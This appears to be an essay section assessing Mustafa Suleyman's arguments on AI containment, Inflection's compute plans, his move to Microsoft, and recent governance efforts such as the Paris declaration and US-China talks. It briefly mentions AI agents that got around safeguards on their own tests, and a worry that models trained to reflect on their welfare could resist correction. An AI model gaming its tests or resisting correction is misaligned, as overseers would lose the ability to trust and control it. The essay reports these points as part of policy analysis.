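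Suleyman partly foresaw this change. When Wiblin asked whether national security officials might try to reduce open-sourcing because it gave strategic technology to rivals, he thought it quite likely. They didn't discuss what would happen if most people were downloading the rival's models. Once that happens, an American developer that keeps its weights private mainly loses users to a Chinese one. Any serious limit on open-sourcing would have to include China, and China itself may be the most likely to impose one. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

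### Regulation and licensing

When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman which duties should become law, he named three. He said developers should have to disclose the size of their latest model. He also wanted a framework for harmful capabilities, so that a model cannot coach a novice through making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Finally, he said AI models should have no part in elections, so a chatbot would refuse even to explain the difference between two candidates.

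He knew people could get around the third rule by using Llama 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion for campaigning, whatever the law said. He still wanted the big providers to forbid this use, to make it harder and "a little bit more taboo". This aim is modest and sensible, though voters would lose a useful source of information along with the propaganda.

The book goes further than a duty to report and proposes licences, with requirements that get stricter as a system becomes more capable. Licensing would let a government refuse permission for a system, rather than only learn that it exists.

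The European Union has come fairly close to the first of his three rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. They must also test such models for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

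Rules based on model size also go out of date. Developers were already matching GPT-3 with far smaller models in 2023, and a size threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as that trend continues. Licensing by capability, as the book suggests, avoids this problem but depends on tests good enough to settle a legal dispute. Licensing also reaches only those who apply, so a regulator can deny Microsoft a licence but has little power over somebody running a renamed copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server.

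### Declarations and binding limits

Suleyman and Bhaskar want international rules modelled on the nuclear treaties, and a new regulator, the AI Audit Authority, to check what developers are doing. The most detailed agreement so far between governments and AI companies is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Microsoft, Suleyman's current employer, signed it, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers a surprising amount of chapter 14. The developers promise to disclose the known risks of their models and to support outside evaluation. They also promise mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training, as the book proposes with its off switch. Governments and companies agree to share warnings of serious incidents, and governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

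The commitments are also qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not name anyone to decide when that is. The shutdown promise covers operations "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but they affirm only that addressing it is important. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so how much that promise requires depends on how demanding those authorities are.

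The declaration sets no deadlines and no limit on what anyone may build. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) noted that the list remained open, which probably explains the extra governments.

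The Montreal Protocol on CFCs is an example of a binding limit. It set dates by which countries had to cut production, and it restricted trade with countries that had not joined. The only consequence for a company that broke the Paris Call would be some embarrassment if the breach were discovered.

In September 2026 the US announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written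 statement released after the talks.

A channel for communicating about incidents could still be worth having, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was after the Cuban missile crisis. It can keep an accident from turning into a conflict, though it doesn't stop either country from building anything.

The September appeal led by Finland and Norway comes closer to the AI Audit Authority. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, or by November 2027, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity,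 then well before that date anyone will be able to download a model as good at it as today's best closed models.

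## The objection that he was building what he warned about

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that societies need ways of "buying time, slowing down, giving space for more work on the answers". Wiblin read that line back to Suleyman in the 80,000 Hours interview. He pointed out that Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might use it to train a model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4. Wiblin asked whether Suleyman was helping to speed up a race he wished was not going on.

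The objection that Suleyman was adding to the race is harder to answer than a charge of hypocrisy. He blames the race on incentives that no company can resist alone, but companies like Inflection partly create those incentives. A new laboratory with $1.5 billion bids up the price of chips and the pay of researchers, encourages other investors to back its competitors, and gives those competitors another reason to hurry. Suleyman had just written a book about these pressures and understood them better than most founders.

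### How large the plans were

The 100-fold figure was Suleyman's own forecast for the next 18 months, and he thought Inflection could reach it "with the compute that we have". The planned cluster was too small for that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so a run 100 times larger would need about 2 × 10²⁷. Inflection rated its 22,000 chips at 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run would take almost three years even at full rated speed.

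| Size of training run | Time at full rated speed | Time at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times GPT-4 | 105 days | 263 days |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |

Developers seldom get much more than 40 per cent of the rated speed, so only the smaller run would have finished within 18 months. Even that run would have been a big step. Suleyman told Wiblin that the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had astonished people and took only five times the computation.

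Inflection never pushed the frontier forward, which weakens the claim that it sped up the AI race. On 7 March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, its last model under Suleyman, and said the model came close to GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training computation. Twelve days later he left for Microsoft. Still, he had meant to push the frontier forward and had raised the money to try.

### Whether the models would have come anyway

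Suleyman told Wiblin that staying out "certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed". He argued that governments wanted them and researchers wanted to build them, so the best thing a worried person could do was to develop them safely.

Suleyman was probably right that Inflection did not affect whether more powerful models would be built, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have trained successors to GPT-4 without it. But he argues in the book for gaining time, and an extra competitor can make those models arrive sooner. Every laboratory can also give the same answer. They may all be right that the others would continue, but if each continues for that reason, together they sustain the race.

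He also argued that the people who build a technology get to shape it. On the podcast Diary of a CEO he said that the form AI takes is not inevitable, and that he had spent 15 years wrestling with how to intervene. He told Wiblin that safety researchers away from "the coalface" would always be a couple of years behind. This argument has some merit, because it is hard for researchers without access to the strongest models to tell which safeguards work. He added that models got easier to align with each tenfold increase in computation. That was fair about how chatbots behaved in conversation, which had improved a great deal since GPT-3, but it is less reassuring about the agents that have since got around the safeguards on their own tests.

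But researchers could get that access at an existing laboratory, so the argument doesn't explain why the world needed another one. Inflection had also contributed little to safety research by then. Suleyman said it had advanced the state of the art in controlling a model's behaviour but had not published anything on the subject. He said it would hire more people for such work once it was "a little bit bigger".

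His two arguments are also in tension. Wiblin suggested that rivals were not watching Inflection closely enough to change their plans, and Suleyman agreed. He then said that being "at the table" at the White House let Inflection influence outcomes. A company can be too small to affect the race and still large enough to be heard. But Inflection owed its seat to its size and ambitions, and the more influence it gained by growing, the less plausible it would be that its growth did not affect anyone else.

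In July 2023, Inflection made eight voluntary commitments along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included internal and external security testing, protection against insider threats, and a way for third parties to report vulnerabilities. Suleyman told Wiblin that some of them should become law. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Inflection had "pushed all the other companies to do it as well", a larger role than he had claimed in 2023.

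There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best already released, such as GPT-4. By its own account, Inflection never built such a model, so much of what it signed may never have applied to it. However, President Biden built on the commitments in an executive order that October, which required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

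### What the Google board says about insiders

Suleyman's experience at Google is some of the best evidence against his own argument. When he told Wiblin about the company's outside ethics board, he presented its collapse mainly as a case of cancel culture and called it "a complete travesty". A campaign against one member did set off the collapse, and Google's reaction, as Suleyman paraphrased it, was "Why are we messing around with this?" But a company that wanted outside scrutiny could have found new members.

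Few insiders have more leverage than Suleyman had as a founder negotiating the sale of DeepMind. Yet after years of work on its governance, he concluded that the company had in a way never been independent. "Naturally, power doesn't want that", he said of outside oversight. When Wiblin asked what smaller step might be realistic, Suleyman said he was "really stuck".

An insider can still improve a product or win an argument about a release, but binding the company is harder because the owners can undo whatever they have allowed. If Suleyman could not bind Google from such a strong position, his intentions alone were not enough to support a promise that he would restrain Inflection.

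### "Not an AGI company"

Suleyman made Wiblin a fairly specific promise. He said Inflection was "not an AGI company", meaning that it was not trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most tasks. He said it was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement, and that he would step back from both when that became necessary. In his view, a very large chatbot without them was not dangerous to train, and the main threat to the nation-state was the spread of power to too many people.

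But the large general model is the expensive part. Once a company has one, it can add tools and longer tasks much more cheaply, which is how the leading laboratories later built their agents. Inflection could have stayed away from autonomy for years and still done most of the work needed for it. Suleyman also gave no test for when to step back, so the decision would have been his.

Besides the spread of power, Suleyman worried about the misuse of centralised power, which he called "equally bad" in the same answer. A private company with one of the largest AI clusters in the world is an example of centralised power, and keeping its models closed does not reduce the danger that it will misuse that power.

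Wiblin had asked about the training runs, and Pi's narrow design, though a good answer to a different question, did not address them, since refusing to write code did not make the runs any smaller. When Wiblin remarked that the chatbot seemed distant from the book's concerns, Suleyman more or less agreed. He said that most of the threats in the book were for states to deal with, and that Inflection was trying to make a product that people loved and that was as safe as it could be. His candid reply makes Inflection sound like an ordinary company with a careful product.

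### The conflict of interest

Suleyman told Wiblin that he could see why his position on open-weight models looked like "just reinforcing my own success", and called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He still believed he was right, and hoped that other people would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he did not run an AI company and that he agreed.

That exchange suggests that a speaker's interest is a reason to discount claims he asks people to take on trust, but not arguments they can check for themselves. Anyone can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, or how much it costs to remove the open-weight models' safeguards. Suleyman's assurances that Pi resisted every known jailbreak and that Inflection's planned training runs were safe rested much more on his word, so his interest matters in judging them.

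Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, takes a similar view of the industry. He writes that AI companies are flawed messengers, since they can be suspected of marketing or of trying to capture their regulators, but that people should take their warnings seriously. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers have reason to be wary of him too, but should still take his argument seriously.

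Self-interest can also affect what a speaker leaves out. The three legal duties that Suleyman proposed to Wiblin, on model size, weapons and elections, would have burdened Inflection little. It already published its computing power, and a chatbot for supportive conversation could work without discussing politics. He proposed nothing to Wiblin that might have stopped Inflection's next training run. This fits the suspicion that founders prefer the containment that restricts them least, but it would also fit if Suleyman had already done what he thought everyone should do. The licences he proposed in the book could have burdened the company much more.

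### The move to Microsoft

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. Microsoft (2024) announced that Suleyman would lead Copilot, its AI assistant, and that the teams behind the Bing search engine and the Edge browser would report to him. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, but according to press reports it paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit.

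Regulators examined whether Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team amounted to a takeover. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because it found Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered it a merger but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The British finding gives Suleyman's defence some support, since a company whose loss hardly affected the chatbot market had probably not been pushing rivals to build AI faster.

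Pi kept running after most of the people who had made it left. Under a new chief executive, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, and in August 2024 it said it would limit free use of the chatbot. It also planned to offer its models to commercial customers, though only a year earlier Suleyman had presented not offering such access as a precaution. The limits he had described to Wiblin were product decisions, and they changed when the company changed its business. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation did not prevent these changes.

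At Microsoft, Suleyman came under a much firmer limit than any voluntary commitment or ethics board in his career had set. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the computation it could use to train a model. The cap existed for commercial reasons, and it lasted because OpenAI had an interest in enforcing it. Suleyman doesn't seem to have valued it as a safeguard. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he told Fortune. The two companies revised the contract at the end of October 2025, and on 6 November he announced Microsoft's superintelligence team.

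His explanation for the change is mostly about business. In June 2026, in the episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder titled *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he told the host, Nilay Patel, that superintelligence would be "basically the most valuable technology of all time" and that a company of Microsoft's size could not depend on somebody else for it forever. He had told Bloomberg that the chance to develop AI independently was a big part of why he joined. If so, he wanted that chance by March 2024, about six months after telling Wiblin that he was not trying to build a superintelligence. He did not claim that superintelligence had become any safer in between.

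Bloomberg's interviewer, Mishal Husain, suggested that Suleyman sounded more sanguine than in 2023 and asked if that was because of where he was. He said no. He still wanted a financial stability board for AI and audits of its progress, but he saw no need for emergency regulation and welcomed talks on winding back parts of the EU's AI Act. Patel suspected that AI executives had softened their talk of replacing workers because of the political backlash. Suleyman replied that his beliefs had not changed in the previous six months, and pointed to the book he had written three years earlier.

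### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) tries to reconcile his warnings with his new job. Under the heading "Containment is necessary", he admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to keep a system safe when its makers intend it to keep getting smarter than they are. His solution is to build more limited AI that tends to specialise in particular problems and has "real restrictions on autonomy". His main example is a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's diagnostic puzzles, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent.

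In the essay, Suleyman uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" a system. In the book, the word also covered the power to shut down a whole technology, which the essay's definition leaves out.

Suleyman's promises at Microsoft were stronger than any he had made at Inflection. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not go on developing a system that might "run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He had written a month earlier that nobody knew how to guarantee safety, so together these statements amount to a promise to stop at some point. He called for audits and more government involvement, but did not say who outside Microsoft could decide when that point had come.

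In the LessWrong discussion of Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the person who shared the essay expected some people to accuse him of "safety washing" but read it as an honest attempt to face the future. Another contributor did not trust him to take any ethical concern about digital minds seriously. The essay rejects talk of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took Microsoft's new team as a sign that the company meant to catch up in that race. Bloomberg cited an industry watcher who thought Suleyman's caution might clash with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI.

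Seven months later the commercial side looked stronger. Microsoft released seven models in June 2026, and Suleyman described the main one, MAI-Thinking-1, to Decoder as "general-purpose". He wanted a "hill-climbing machine" that could improve Microsoft's models against any objective the company chose. He named agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and runs software over many steps, as one of the most important uses. Microsoft was also building a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, a project much closer to what he had promised. But the main model was a general one for businesses to build agents on, and it had more in common with the systems he had said in 2023 he was not building than with Pi.

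### Anthropic and the frontier

By September 2026 Suleyman was warning about a competitor. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports Suleyman's view that Anthropic's way of training its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that speculates about the model's welfare and consciousness, because he thinks a system with ideas about its own suffering would be much harder to contain.

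He also has a conflict of interest here, because Microsoft both competes with Anthropic and buys its models. Researchers can still test the claim by checking whether models trained in this way resist correction more than others do, and a bad result would matter regardless of who predicted it.

On 7 December he told a Fortune conference that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, also reports him saying that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". This is much the same argument from inevitability that he used in 2023. He added that Microsoft was "deliberately" two or three months behind the frontier because being at the very front cost so much.

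In 2023 Wiblin had asked him about Anthropic's supposed policy of following close behind the leaders to avoid driving the race, and Suleyman did not believe Anthropic was holding back. His own version is open to the same doubt. In June he had told Decoder that it was "a great relief" to be "pursuing the absolute frontier", and that building a great laboratory would take Microsoft another two or three years. That sounds more like a company that started late than one holding back. The cost he had in mind may also have been money. A gap of two or three months is shorter than AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail on cybersecurity, so even a deliberate delay of that length would leave Microsoft still firmly in the race.
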